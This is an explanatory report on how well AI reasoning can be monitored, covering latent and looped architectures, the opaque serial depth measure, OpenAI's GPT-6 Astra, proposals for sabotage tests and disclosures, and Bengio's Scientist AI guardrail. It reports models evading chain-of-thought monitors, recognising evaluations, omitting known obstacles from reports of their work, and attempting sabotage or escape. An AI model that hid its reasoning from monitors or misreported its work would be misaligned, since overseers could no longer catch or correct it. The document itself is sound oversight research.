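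Both models were tiny by the standards of 2026, and later models that pass vectors the way Coconut does, such as CODI, have not yet shown better performance. Training is a large part of the difficulty. As Astral Codex Ten points out, human text is full of people reasoning in words, and a model learns to reason partly by imitating them, but it has no examples of reasoning in vectors to copy. Training on existing text is also fast because the computer can process every token of a passage at once, whereas it must compute the vectors in a chain one after another.

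So a developer who refuses to use full latent reasoning seems to lose little for now. That would change if someone solved the training problem, and developers would then face much more pressure to adopt full latent reasoning than to loop a few layers.

### Measuring hidden computation

In 2026, Jonah Brown-Cohen, David Lindner and Rohin Shah proposed a measure called opaque serial depth. It is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that does not pass through something people can read. If people can read tokens but not internal vectors, the four-layer model above gives these results:

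| Design | Longest path without readable text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model that writes 1,000 tokens | 4 layers |
| Looped model that writes 1,000 tokens | 8 layers |
| Latent reasoner that passes on 1,000 vectors | 4,000 layers |

The first two figures do not grow with the length of the reasoning, because each token interrupts the path, but the third grows with every step.

"Layer" is an informal term, and new architectures can pack different amounts of work into one. Redwood Research therefore counts basic operations on pairs of numbers. For a standard transformer, this comes to roughly

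$$\text{layers} \times \big(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 17\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector, $n$ is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Take a model with 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of 131,072 tokens. Each layer contributes (4 × 13) + 17 + 17 = 86 operations, so the depth is 8,600. Looping that doubled the number of layers would raise it to 17,200. If the unlooped model reasoned through 1,000 vectors instead, its depth would be 8.6 million.

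Redwood found no open-source reasoning model with a depth above 17,000. Redwood would be surprised if any company's private model had more than twice that depth, although outsiders cannot check this.

A developer can calculate this number from a design before training starts, but can't test monitorability that early. The number measures how much hidden reasoning a model could do, which may be far more than it actually does. It also treats tokens as readable if the model first learned them from human text, even if later training has turned the reasoning into jargon. Redwood admits that the number can also be misleadingly high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high depth because of long chains of operations that involve very little computing.

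### DiffusionGemma

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma shows how much the answer depends on what people can read. Most language models write from left to right, but DiffusionGemma fills a block of text with random tokens and then revises the whole block over many steps. Each step passes the next step the current draft and, for every position, a vector of probabilities over possible tokens.

If nobody can read those vectors, the hidden path runs through all the revision steps, and the model's opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. Researchers who audited DiffusionGemma in June 2026 found they could force the information between steps into tokens without hurting performance. Counting those tokens as readable reduced the depth to 1.1 times that of Gemma 4. Tests of monitorability also gave similar results for the two models.

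The audit did find one kind of opacity that depth does not capture. Any token in the block can change at any step, so the model does not have to reason in the order of the text. This makes it harder to reconstruct how the model arrived at an answer, even when every intermediate draft is legible.

A follow-up by other researchers kept only the most likely token at each position. Performance dropped at first because the model often got stuck repeating one token, but gentler sampling, with 96 steps instead of 48, mostly prevented this. The researchers had to search for tasks in which the less likely candidates mattered. In one, the model picks a letter and then writes the letter three places later in the alphabet, and it usually chose G and J. When the researchers raised the probability of H as the first letter but kept G the most likely, the second letter changed from J to K. The less likely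 candidates in the vector therefore affected the output, but people could still understand what the vector represented.

They also looked at whether DiffusionGemma used its written reasoning. On easier problems, it often settled on an answer before it had finished the reasoning, so the text was partly an explanation added afterwards. It settled on an answer later when the reasoning mattered to the result.

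More hidden computation therefore does not necessarily make a model harder to monitor. But DiffusionGemma started as an ordinary text model, and its vectors are lists of probabilities for known tokens. A looped transformer passes on raw internal vectors whose numbers don't correspond to particular tokens, so this success may not carry over to it.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its unreleased Astra model with recurrent depth. Hashim writes that the report relied on an anonymous source "with knowledge of Astra's development". Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* reports that OpenAI said the same day it would deploy Astra with additional monitoring of its chain of thought.

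Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, thought the company seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, called the move "potentially reckless" in an interview for *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step* (Kahn, 2026).

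Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation "is within a factor of two of GPT-4". He said that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought and would share more about the architecture later. He expected monitoring to get harder, but for reasons that did not depend on architectural changes.

The original claim came from one unnamed source, but OpenAI came close to confirming it. Hashim notes that Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and Kahn reports that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI has not disclosed how many layers GPT-4 has, so outsiders cannot turn "a factor of two" into a number or check it.

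Astral Codex Ten finds Pachocki's argument fairly reasonable as far as it goes. Developers have been adding layers for years, from 48 in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3, and hardly anyone has complained. If GPT-4 had 120 layers and Astra has the equivalent of 180, Astra is no more opaque than an ordinary model with 180 layers. Any rule against hidden reasoning should apply to depth, however the developer achieves it.

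The same doubling looks larger when compared with past growth in depth. Open-source models have barely become deeper in recent years because developers have relied on longer written reasoning instead, and Redwood estimates that doubling a model's depth by looping is equivalent to years of ordinary growth. Full latent reasoning could multiply depth a thousandfold, so this increase is still tiny by comparison.

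Several of the researchers Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra itself than about what would follow it. Once one leading company has used loops, its competitors have a reason to copy it and go further. Loops are also easy to extend. A company that wanted another 100 ordinary layers would have to train a much larger model, but a company that already trains looped models can increase the number of loops. Even a limited use of loops may therefore add more risk than its effect on monitoring suggests.

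Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, all three had voiced worries that the company's newer models might be able to hide more of their reasoning. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The three dispute the company's account.

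### Astra's control of its own chain of thought

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI had introduced a test of whether a model can change its reasoning text on demand. The company calls this ability "CoT controllability", although it has little to do with people's ability to control the model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes more than 13,000 tasks, each pairing a question from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning. The model might have to reason only in lowercase letters or add a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of reasoning texts that follow the instruction.

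The 13 models in that study rarely complied. The best current frontier model did so 15.4% of the time and the worst 0.1%. A model's reasoning often included a statement that it was breaking the instruction, but the model kept breaking it. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but scores fell when a model reasoned for longer. One open model's score fell by more than a factor of ten during reinforcement learning. OpenAI found the low scores reassuring, because a model that cannot change the style of its reasoning is probably also bad at disguising its content.

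Astra scored far higher. Financial Express gives these figures from Astra's system card, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

A model that can follow instructions about the style of its reasoning may not be able to hide a plan. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests in an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at getting past monitors. An innocent chain of thought is decent evidence of innocent reasoning if the model can rarely change its reasoning on request. A high score for control mainly weakens that evidence.

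### What monitors can still detect

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. OpenAI used one monitor that saw only the reasoning, one that saw only the model's actions and outputs, and one that saw both, which is the type it uses in practice. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the finding that the combined monitor also did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths.

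Losing readable reasoning matters more for some kinds of misbehaviour than for others. Many severe acts, such as destroying data, would be obvious without it. But if a model deliberately does poor safety research, its actions may look like honest mistakes, and only the reasoning would show the difference. OpenAI points out in its *Safety overview* (2026) that the most worrying results came from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection. The company found no sign that Astra could hide a long chain of reasoning inside unrelated text, which suggests that tasks that require a lot of written reasoning are still fairly easy to monitor.

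However, fewer tasks now require written reasoning. Astra could still do many more tasks than earlier models when OpenAI prevented it from writing any reasoning, including tasks that called for an immediate numerical answer. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggested that the length of task Astra can manage this way, measured by how long a person would take, may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI does not plan to offer a version without reasoning, but Astra can still use this ability when it writes little reasoning.

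OpenAI justified releasing Astra partly by its better behaviour. The company replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra, compared with 73 by Sol. This comparison is reliable only if the monitor worked equally well on both. If it caught serious actions by Astra at less than half the rate it caught Sol's, Astra could have behaved just as badly. A drop that large seems unlikely for conspicuous actions, such as deleting data or switching off a safeguard, but any such comparison is less certain when a model is harder to monitor.

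Astra also wrote that it might be undergoing a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model wrote this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. That check again relies on the model writing down any suspicion that it is being tested.

### GPT-6.2 Astra and the perplexity data

OpenAI published its next system card, for GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. The AI blog thezvi quotes the card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The newer model also showed more signs of recognising evaluations. The two models did about equally well on most alignment tests, but GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. Monitors with access to both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage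 or escape.

The blog's author concludes that OpenAI has no apparent plan to fix the problem and that monitoring the chain of thought will soon be of little value where it matters most. The first claim is too harsh. According to the September card, OpenAI was trying to reverse the increase in control, studying training that encourages openness, and looking into monitors that read a model's internal activity. But none of this had stopped the decline by the next release.

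Later that month, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* published data on how well the company's models predict text before any training in reasoning. The measure is log-perplexity:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

Here $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token $x_i$ that actually came next, and $N$ is the number of tokens. Lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's recent models are below 0.8. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.91 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) also reports a score of 0.76, which corresponds to a probability of about 47%.

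According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, perplexity differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then dropped a lot by GPT-6.2. Monitorability deteriorated during that recent period of rapid improvement. This fits Pachocki's view that more intelligent models need to write less down, since a model that predicts better can do more in a single pass.

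But the data does not establish that intelligence rather than architecture caused the change. A deeper model generally predicts text better, so looping could have both lowered Astra's perplexity and reduced its need to write out its reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure the benefit of reasoning in text, which makes models more capable without changing their perplexity. The figures come from OpenAI's internal code, and OpenAI admits it had little data to test on.

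### Architecture or training?

OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It is also fairly confident that graders put no significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. *Astra is hard to monitor* summarizes the company's position as that monitorability declines as capability rises. The essay also quotes Pachocki's admission that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

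Some of the evidence supports OpenAI. Astra's control increased during reinforcement learning, when the architecture normally stays the same, so training must have contributed. The increase also started before Astra. The odds of following an instruction about the reasoning rose about elevenfold from GPT-5.5 Thinking to GPT-5.6 Sol, and about eightfold from Sol to Astra. If Sol had no loops, something else caused the first jump, but OpenAI has not published Sol's architecture, so whether it had loops is unknown.

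The evidence from reinforcement learning is also incomplete. In OpenAI's earlier study, more of this training was associated with less control, and the system card acknowledges that Astra differs from previous models in this respect. Astra's architecture could explain why the same kind of training had the opposite effect. A model that can do more work between tokens depends less on the exact wording of its reasoning, so training might leave it freer to change that wording.

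Redwood considers the cause unclear but thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Looping should improve performance without written reasoning, as seen in Astra, but better training could do the same. Inc. Russia's account of the OpenAI study lists architecture as one cause of less transparent reasoning, alongside capability, training methods and efforts to save computing power. This need not contradict the system card, which rules out architecture as the cause of Astra's greater control, because loops could still reduce how much the model needs to write.

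No published study has separated the two effects. To separate them, researchers would have to train two models on the same data with the same reinforcement learning, one with loops and one without, and compare how easy they are to monitor and how well they perform without written reasoning. They would also need a third model without loops that has as many layers as the looped model has after looping, to test whether loops matter beyond the depth they add. A smaller experiment would vary the number of loops in a single model.

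The result would determine whether removing the loops is worthwhile. If loops caused most of the decline, OpenAI could recover much of its ability to monitor Astra's successors by removing them and accepting a somewhat more expensive model. If general capability caused it, removing the loops would sacrifice performance for little benefit, and OpenAI would have to make a different sacrifice to keep its models monitorable. Inc. Russia describes one option from the company's earlier research, which is to use a smaller model that reasons at length. Such a model sometimes matches a stronger one that writes little. It is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power and takes longer to answer.

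## Banning an architecture or testing the result

The argument over Astra raised the question of what a developer should promise in advance. Under an architecture rule, a developer commits not to build a given type of model, such as one that reasons in vectors. Under a result rule, the developer can build any type of model, but the model has to pass a stated safety test, such as a test of whether people can still oversee it.

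Researchers who now disagree about whether to ban an architecture or test the result co-wrote a position paper in July 2025 (Korbak et al.). Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind. The paper's recommendations on measuring and reporting monitorability did not settle what a developer should refuse to do.

### Testing whether a monitor can catch the model

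Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argued for a result rule in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (2026). He thinks latent reasoning is bad almost entirely because it could help a model hide sabotage. AI companies' risk reports rely heavily on the claim that current models can't carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. Hubinger gave two reasons to believe this: the sabotage is hard enough that models have to plan it in writing, and they are not good at controlling what they write. OpenAI later published Astra's much higher score for changing its reasoning on demand, which weakens the second reason.

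People who defend latent reasoning mostly predict that it will not weaken oversight. They hope that interpretability tools, which researchers use to study a network's internal vectors, will let people check reasoning that never becomes text. Some people who want to reward the chain of thought expect that rewarding it will lead models to write out more of their thinking. Hubinger responded that if these predictions are right, a test should be able to confirm them.

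He therefore proposed that companies use a model internally only if it fails to complete difficult sabotage tasks without a monitor catching it. In broad terms, testers give the model an ordinary task and a forbidden one while a monitor of similar ability watches. They try to get the model's best effort because they want to know whether it could fool the monitor, not whether it would choose to. The monitor can use any interpretability technique the company uses in practice.

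A company whose model fails the test can improve the monitor or remove whatever made the model harder to watch. A testing rule also applies when the architecture has not changed. One commenter on the post noted that models get better at reasoning without text as they grow, even if developers never put pressure on the chain of thought. An architecture rule would not stop this. Banning loops would also not have prevented Astra's greater control over its reasoning, if OpenAI is right that architecture did not cause it.

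### Deciding before the model exists

The critic who replied to Hubinger in the most detail preferred his rule to no commitment, but argued that an architecture rule would hold up better in a competitive industry. A company applies a result rule to a finished model, after many people have worked hard on it and want to release it. They can dispute whether the testers pushed the model too hard, or whether the test resembles real use. The critic expected companies to settle these disputes in favour of using the model, and to have them again with every new one.

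Undoing an architectural choice is also extremely expensive because the company has to retrain the model. The critic thought a company would more likely give the finished model a little extra training and then argue about whether that had fixed the problem.

The invented example used earlier shows why timing matters. A technique adds 20 units of value and 50 units of expected harm, so a developer who counts all of the harm should leave it out. But suppose that removing it after training would mean losing another 40 units. The developer would then lose 60 units to avoid 50 units of harm, and so would keep the technique even though their estimate of the danger hadn't changed.

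Hubinger replied that it is easier to get a technique dropped with clear evidence that it damages monitorability than with suspicion alone. In the example, a test result that raised the expected harm from 50 to 100 units would justify giving up even 60 units. A test could also show that the technique is harmless, and then an architecture rule would sacrifice 20 units for no benefit.

Both arguments fit into one calculation. Suppose the technique is equally likely to be harmless or to add 100 units of expected harm. An architecture rule always costs 20 units. Under a result rule, the developer loses nothing if the technique is harmless. If it is dangerous, the developer loses 20 units plus the retraining cost $C$ when the test catches the danger, and 100 units when the test misses it. If the test misses a real danger with probability $m$, the expected loss is

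$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-m)(20 + C) + 100m\big]$$

| Retraining cost | Test never misses | Test misses 20% of dangers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 units | 15 | 22 |
| 40 units | 30 | 34 |

With these numbers, testing the result is better than banning the architecture only when retraining is cheap and the test is reliable. Testing a small prototype first would cut the retraining cost, but the problem might not appear in a small model.

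The critic also doubted that the evidence would arrive in time. A new architecture might make little difference to the first model that uses it but cause later generations to improve faster at reasoning without text. Suppose models can do two-minute tasks without writing anything, and this length doubles with each generation under the ordinary design but triples under the new one. The first model with the new design manages six minutes instead of four, a difference people could easily attribute to something else. By the fourth generation, the new design manages 162 minutes instead of 32, but the company may depend on it too much to give it up. The critic therefore wanted to contest such designs now, before companies invest heavily in them.

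This is a stronger objection to waiting for proof about an architecture than to Hubinger's rule. His test would block the fourth-generation model if it could fool its monitor, whatever the cause. By then, though, complying would be very expensive for the company.

### Dangers nobody has thought to test for

A sabotage test covers only the kinds of misbehaviour its designers thought of. People who read a chain of thought sometimes notice problems they were not looking for. The critic argued that relying on tests alone would miss such problems and make a model seem safer than it is. The pneumonia researchers gave up their neural network because they had a similar worry about errors they did not know to look for.

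The critic also mentioned an argument that latent reasoning might make models more likely to scheme. Hubinger's test would not detect a greater inclination to scheme, because it measures only whether a model can evade a monitor. Nobody has shown that latent reasoning has this effect, so the possibility is a reason for caution more than an established drawback.

### Where to draw the line

A rule against an architecture has to define what it bans. One commenter thought "neuralese" was too vague a term to enforce consistently, and preferred Hubinger's test. Another distinguished two problems. Reasoning text can gradually become unreadable during training, which is hard to define precisely. Developers can also build architectures with no limit on how much computing a model does between readable steps, which the commenter said a rule could define mathematically. The commenter gave this second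 possibility only about a 25% chance of becoming a problem, but thought it could quickly become much more dangerous.

Such a rule could limit opaque serial depth, the measure of hidden computation, but the limit is hard to choose. A ban on unlimited hidden reasoning would rule out full latent reasoning but allow a few loops. A cap low enough to rule out loops that double a model's depth would also rule out an ordinary model with twice as many layers.

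A cap on depth could exclude the wrong model. By one count, DiffusionGemma had far greater depth than a comparable text model, yet the two were about equally easy to monitor. *How transparent is DiffusionGemma and why it matters* recommends that developers audit any new architecture that does more of its computing in latent form. Methods for these audits are still immature. The post lists 24 open problems, and Shah and Farquhar say their team hopes the work will help set standard practices.

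In September 2026, Shah and Anca Dragan wrote *The case for reasoning transparency* for the DeepMind Institute, which Google and Google DeepMind had just set up to publish essays on AGI. Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* reports that the essay discusses two options: limiting opaque serial depth, or requiring developers to show that less transparent systems are just as easy to monitor.

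A regulator could combine the two approaches by capping depth but exempting any developer who can prove that oversight has not suffered. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as *Edwards v National Coal Board* did for mine owners, and would have allowed DiffusionGemma. Hubinger's critic also wanted both kinds of commitment, because an architecture rule would make safety depend somewhat less on the tests and give interpretability researchers more time. However, a developer who had to train a full-size model to qualify for the exemption would face the same temptation to use that model.

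### Disclosure as a third option

A company could also publish how monitorable its models are without promising to reach a particular score. Hubinger's critic thought companies would then have less reason to game the tests, because no release would depend on them, and could report tests too experimental to use in deciding whether a model is safe.

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), published a week after Astra's release, asks companies for three kinds of information. The first is how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow. Redwood suggests that companies report opaque serial depth for every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. It includes internal prototypes, partly because a bad architecture is easier to abandon early.

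Outsiders could interview employees rather than inspect the designs, and employees would also have a way to report false statements. Redwood suggests that companies express a model's depth as a multiple of an openly available model's depth. Outsiders could interpret that figure, whereas they cannot interpret Pachocki's comparison of Astra with GPT-4.

Depth can miss some hidden activity. AI agents that share parts of their internal state instead of writing messages may communicate in ways people can't read while adding little to the measured depth. Redwood wants companies to describe such arrangements separately. It also proposes comparing a new method's effect on a model's overall performance with its effect on performance without written reasoning. An unusually large gain without written reasoning would suggest that the model is doing more of its reasoning internally.

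Redwood also asks companies to publish their evidence on how architecture and training affect monitorability. Outside experts would see the unredacted results, run their own experiments and report their findings, perhaps every six months.

Finally, each company would publish a policy on architectures that allow much more latent reasoning. The policy would explain which designs the company considers risky, what evidence would be enough to approve one, and how it weighs performance against monitorability. Redwood would also like to know roughly what share of research staff and computing power goes into such designs. This policy would partly answer the objection about timing, because the company would have to say what counts as good evidence before it had a finished model to defend.

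### Five things to report

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, published in November, propose disclosures that would fit into existing system cards. They argue that monitoring works only if five conditions hold, and choose something for developers to report on each:

| Condition | One way it can fail | What developers would report |
|---|---|---|
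| The model needs written reasoning for complex tasks | It reasons in vectors instead | Access for approved outsiders to the raw reasoning and relevant details of the architecture |
| People can read the text | The text drifts into compressed jargon | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The text reflects the model's actual computation | The model picks an answer and justifies it afterwards | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
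| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The model's reasoning persuades the monitor that the behaviour is allowed | The share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses |
| Reading the reasoning improves monitoring | A monitor that sees only actions does just as well | Detection rates with and without the reasoning |

The order of the conditions helps with diagnosis. If several measures get worse together, the earliest condition to fail indicates where the trouble started.

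Davies and Bearman picked these measures from 21 candidates, which they scored on how informative they were and how easily a company could report them or an outsider check them. One rejected candidate was the amount of training pressure on the chain of thought. They call this the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning, but companies regard it as highly sensitive and outsiders can't verify it. A company could therefore report all five measures without revealing that its graders had read the model's reasoning.

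Their audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that all three fully report how much a monitor benefits from reading a model's reasoning, and partly report on the other four conditions. The companies use different tests and definitions, so their results are hard to compare. For example, Google DeepMind has called the monitorability of its Gemini 4 Argon model "more challenging compared to past models", but there is no common scale for comparing its decline with Astra's.

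Davies and Bearman also want companies to explain how the monitor they tested differs from the one they use. This also matters for Hubinger's rule, because a good test result does not help if the monitor is switched off. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have detected the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, but the monitor was not running at the time.

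Disclosure could make restraint easier to sustain. A company may accept some loss of performance to keep its models monitorable, but only if it can see that its competitors are doing the same. Public reporting would also embarrass a company that let monitorability decline, but Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure may not be enough. OpenAI reported the decline in Astra's monitorability, attracted heavy criticism and released the model anyway.

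Constantin writes that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the monitorability reports requested in the position paper go to the AI Office, which supervises such models. The reports give officials information they might not otherwise get, but competitors can't use them to check on each other unless someone publishes them.

### What the industry has accepted

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief: Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from January 2026, recommends that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, "all else equal". The preference would last until interpretability methods give people similar insight. The Forum also wants developers to publish monitorability tests and use the scores when choosing algorithms, data and architectures.

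For example, the Forum says a developer might decline a change that would slightly increase a model's capability but make its chain of thought much less legible. It adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations, and that rewarding good reasoning steps, for instance, could turn out to be worth some loss of monitorability.

The Forum accepts design restraint here, but in the easiest case, where the gain is small, the loss of oversight is large, and almost any way of weighing them favours restraint. It gives no guidance on a large gain with a moderate loss, or on a design such as looping that mainly saves money. "All else equal" also leaves much to the developer's judgement, since companies usually consider a new architecture because it offers some advantage.

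The issue came up again in October 2026, when the three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed published an open letter to its board members and safety committees. All three had co-written the 2025 position paper. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they urged the company to keep its frontier models monitorable, honor its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, and stay open to discussion with other safety researchers.

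OpenAI replied the next day. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it stood by the dismissals but agreed with the letter that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". Constantin reports that Pachocki had already warned against a race toward AI that can't be monitored.

In its reply, reported in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI accepts that a commitment is necessary. It points to its published research on monitorability and says it is finalising contracts with outside assessors, but it does not name an architecture it will avoid or a score its models have to reach. A promise to preserve "monitorability" sounds more like a rule about results than a ban on an architecture, and would let OpenAI keep using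 loops if it could show that oversight still worked.

An industry-wide commitment also needs a way to check that companies keep it. Redwood's plan relies on employees being willing to talk to outsiders. Korbak's job included working with the outside evaluator METR, and Understanding AI reports that he says OpenAI told him it had dismissed him over how he communicated with METR. OpenAI says that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that many of its researchers already work with outside safety organisations. The three researchers fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If they are right, outside assessors will learn less from interviewing OpenAI's staff and will need more direct access to its models.

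## Building a system that predicts but does not act: Scientist AI

Developers want to monitor a model mainly because it might be pursuing a goal they did not choose. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who helped develop modern neural networks, wants to build advanced AI that has no goals to hide. His design, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true and leave action to people, or to separate software that people can inspect.

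### What it means to give up agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) divides agency into intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness, each of which comes in degrees. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness means preferring some outcomes to others, as a chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that only estimated White's chance of winning might have as much knowledge of chess without preferring either result.

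To pursue a goal, a system also has to keep track of what it is trying to do and how far it has got. Scientist AI would have no memory between questions, so the same question would always get the same answer.

Bengio's team argues that a system needs all three parts of agency (intelligence, goals and the ability to act) to escape human control, so removing one would prevent most disasters of this kind. Scientist AI is designed to be intelligent without having goals. The design also limits the system's actions to reporting probabilities, in case some goal-directedness develops anyway.

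Today's language models can acquire goals in two ways. They learn to imitate people, who have goals, and reinforcement learning then rewards them for achieving particular results. The long-term plan for Scientist AI is to avoid both methods and train a new system from scratch.

### Weighing explanations

Scientist AI has two parts. The world model proposes theories that could explain the data and gives each a weight, which depends on how well the theory fits and how short it is:

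$$P(T \mid D) \propto P(D \mid T)\, 2^{-\ell(T)}$$

Here $T$ is a theory, $D$ is the data and $\ell(T)$ is the theory's length in bits. A theory that is 10 bits longer than another has to make the data 1,024 times as probable to get the same weight.

The second part, the inference machine, answers questions by averaging over the theories:

$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(T \mid D)\, P(Y \mid X, T)$$

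where $X$ is the question and $Y$ is a possible answer. No computer could go through every theory, so a neural network learns to approximate the sum.

The averaging is meant to prevent overconfidence. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but only one implies that an action is dangerous. Ordinary training gives a network the same score whether it divides probability between the theories or assigns it all to one. The network could by chance settle on the theory that implies no danger and report that the action is safe. A system that averages over both theories would report a substantial risk.

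However, the world model can only average over theories it has found. Bengio and colleagues compare searching for theories to looking for every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. They would include all existing scientific theories as candidates, but the right one may still be missing.

### Blocking an agent's action

Bengio and colleagues also want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail for AI agents. Before an agent acts, the guardrail estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and it blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

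Consider an invented case in which an agent proposes to delete some old backup files to free up storage. The world model has three explanations of why the files exist:

| Explanation | Weight | Chance of serious harm if it is true | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody needs the files | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Another team occasionally uses them | 25% | 1% | 0.25% |
| They are the only copies of customer records | 5% | 60% | 3.00% |

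The estimated chance of harm is 3.32%. With a threshold of 1%, the guardrail blocks the deletion. A system that relied only on the most likely explanation would have estimated 0.1% and allowed it.

Now suppose an engineer finds a second copy of the customer records, which rules out the third explanation. The other two weights scale up to total 100%, the estimate falls to 0.34%, and the agent is allowed to delete the files. But the estimate would also have been 0.34% if the world model had never included the third explanation, and the agent would then have been allowed to delete the only copies.

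Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a more exact rule. The paper is a formal safety case from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio launched in June 2025 to develop Scientist AI. Its rule compares the probability of harm if the system releases an output, $p_1$, with the probability if it withholds it, $p_0$:

$$\Delta = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

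The system withholds the output if $\Delta$ reaches a limit $\alpha$. If the chance of harm without the deletion is 0.1%, then $\Delta$ is about 3.5 before the engineer's discovery and 1.2 after it, so $\alpha = 2$ leads to the same two decisions.

This rule can be too lenient when a situation is already dangerous. With $\alpha = 2$, it would allow an action that raised the chance of harm from 50% to 80%, because $\Delta$ would be only 1.4. A designer would probably also want to limit the absolute increase. The rule also treats doing nothing as the safe option, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge is not always right. Many outputs that each pass the test could together create a large risk, so the designer needs a separate limit on the total risk over the whole period of use.

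### Keeping goals out of the training

The safety case relies on two changes to ordinary training. The first changes the data, so that a post claiming that a drug is safe becomes a record that someone made the claim. The system then has to estimate whether the drug really is safe. The drug's safety is one possible cause of the post, and another is that the author sells the drug. This is meant to let the system learn from what people write without adopting their beliefs or aims.

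Training also never rewards the system for the consequences of its answers. If developers rewarded it for being right about future elections, it could raise its score by influencing voters. Scientist AI trains on a fixed set of data, so changing the world would not raise its score. Developers cannot choose between versions by comparing their results in use either, so they would have to give up the common practice of trying two versions on customers and keeping the more popular one.

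Some predictions still affect what they predict. If a trusted system predicts a 90% chance that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and the bank may fail. If it predicts a 5% chance, they may stay and the bank may survive. Both forecasts could be accurate, so accuracy alone does not determine which one to publish. The 2025 proposal suggests asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its forecast, although that forecast may be wrong once people see it. In the 2026 version, separate software chooses between such forecasts using explicit rules that people can audit.

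The main theorem in the safety case limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that adds more than a permitted amount of risk even behind its guardrail:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

Bengio and colleagues group untrained, randomly initialised predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. $R$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share.

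They expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would require many errors in the same direction. In their example, it would require a mental-health chatbot's guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be $0.01^{10{,}000}$, or $10^{-20{,}000}$.

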